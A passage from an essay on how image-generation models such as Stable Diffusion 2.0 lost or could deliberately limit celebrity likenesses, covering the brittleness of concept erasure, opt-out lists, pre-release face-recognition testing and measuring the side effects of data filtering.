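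Ten people is still a very short list, and erasure protects less than its inventors first hoped. Gandikota and colleagues thought users with the weights could not easily undo it, but Kamachee and colleagues later described most erasure methods as brittle. *TEA* points out that its celebrity test used ordinary prompts and doesn't show whether an attacker with full access could recover the faces. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, also cite research in which existing erasure methods did not work well when the user gave the model a picture to start from.

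### What a planned limit on likenesses would need

Version 2.0 limited likenesses by accident, so it had nothing that a deliberate limit would require. For example, as far as anyone has shown, it had no list of people to exclude.

A developer could fill such a list with people who ask to be on it, as OpenAI did in 2025, or with whole groups such as politicians. An opt-out list would need a closing date, because anyone who asked after training began would have to wait for the next model or rely on concept erasure. Each entry would need the person's aliases and probably some reference photographs, so that the developer could recognize the person in pictures. Some people may not want to provide those photographs. A rule that covers everybody, like GLIDE's filter or Getty's choice of stock pictures, avoids that problem.

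The developer would then have to test the model before releasing it. GLIDE's makers did this, but with Stable Diffusion 2.0, users were the first to report what the model had lost. A reasonable test would generate pictures for every name and alias on the list, then count the recognisable ones and those without a face, as *TEA* did. It should also check for substitutions, because a model that draws Steve Carell when asked for Robert Downey Jr. is still depicting a real person.

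The last requirement is to measure how much filtering the training data harms the model's other outputs. Comparing small models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, as OpenAI did with GLIDE, is a much cheaper way to find problems than training the full model. Developers can also correct some of the harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, OpenAI's reweighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1% each.

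Han and Li's test would have suited version 2.0 particularly well. They wanted to know whether removing nudity from a model had damaged its ability to depict people in general, so they generated 2,750 pictures of 110 celebrities and had a face-recognition program identify the faces. Stability AI could have run the same test on 1.5 and on a trial version of 2.0 in a day or so. If the program had recognized far fewer celebrities in the 2.0 pictures, the company could have loosened the filter before training the full model, or at least told users what to expect.
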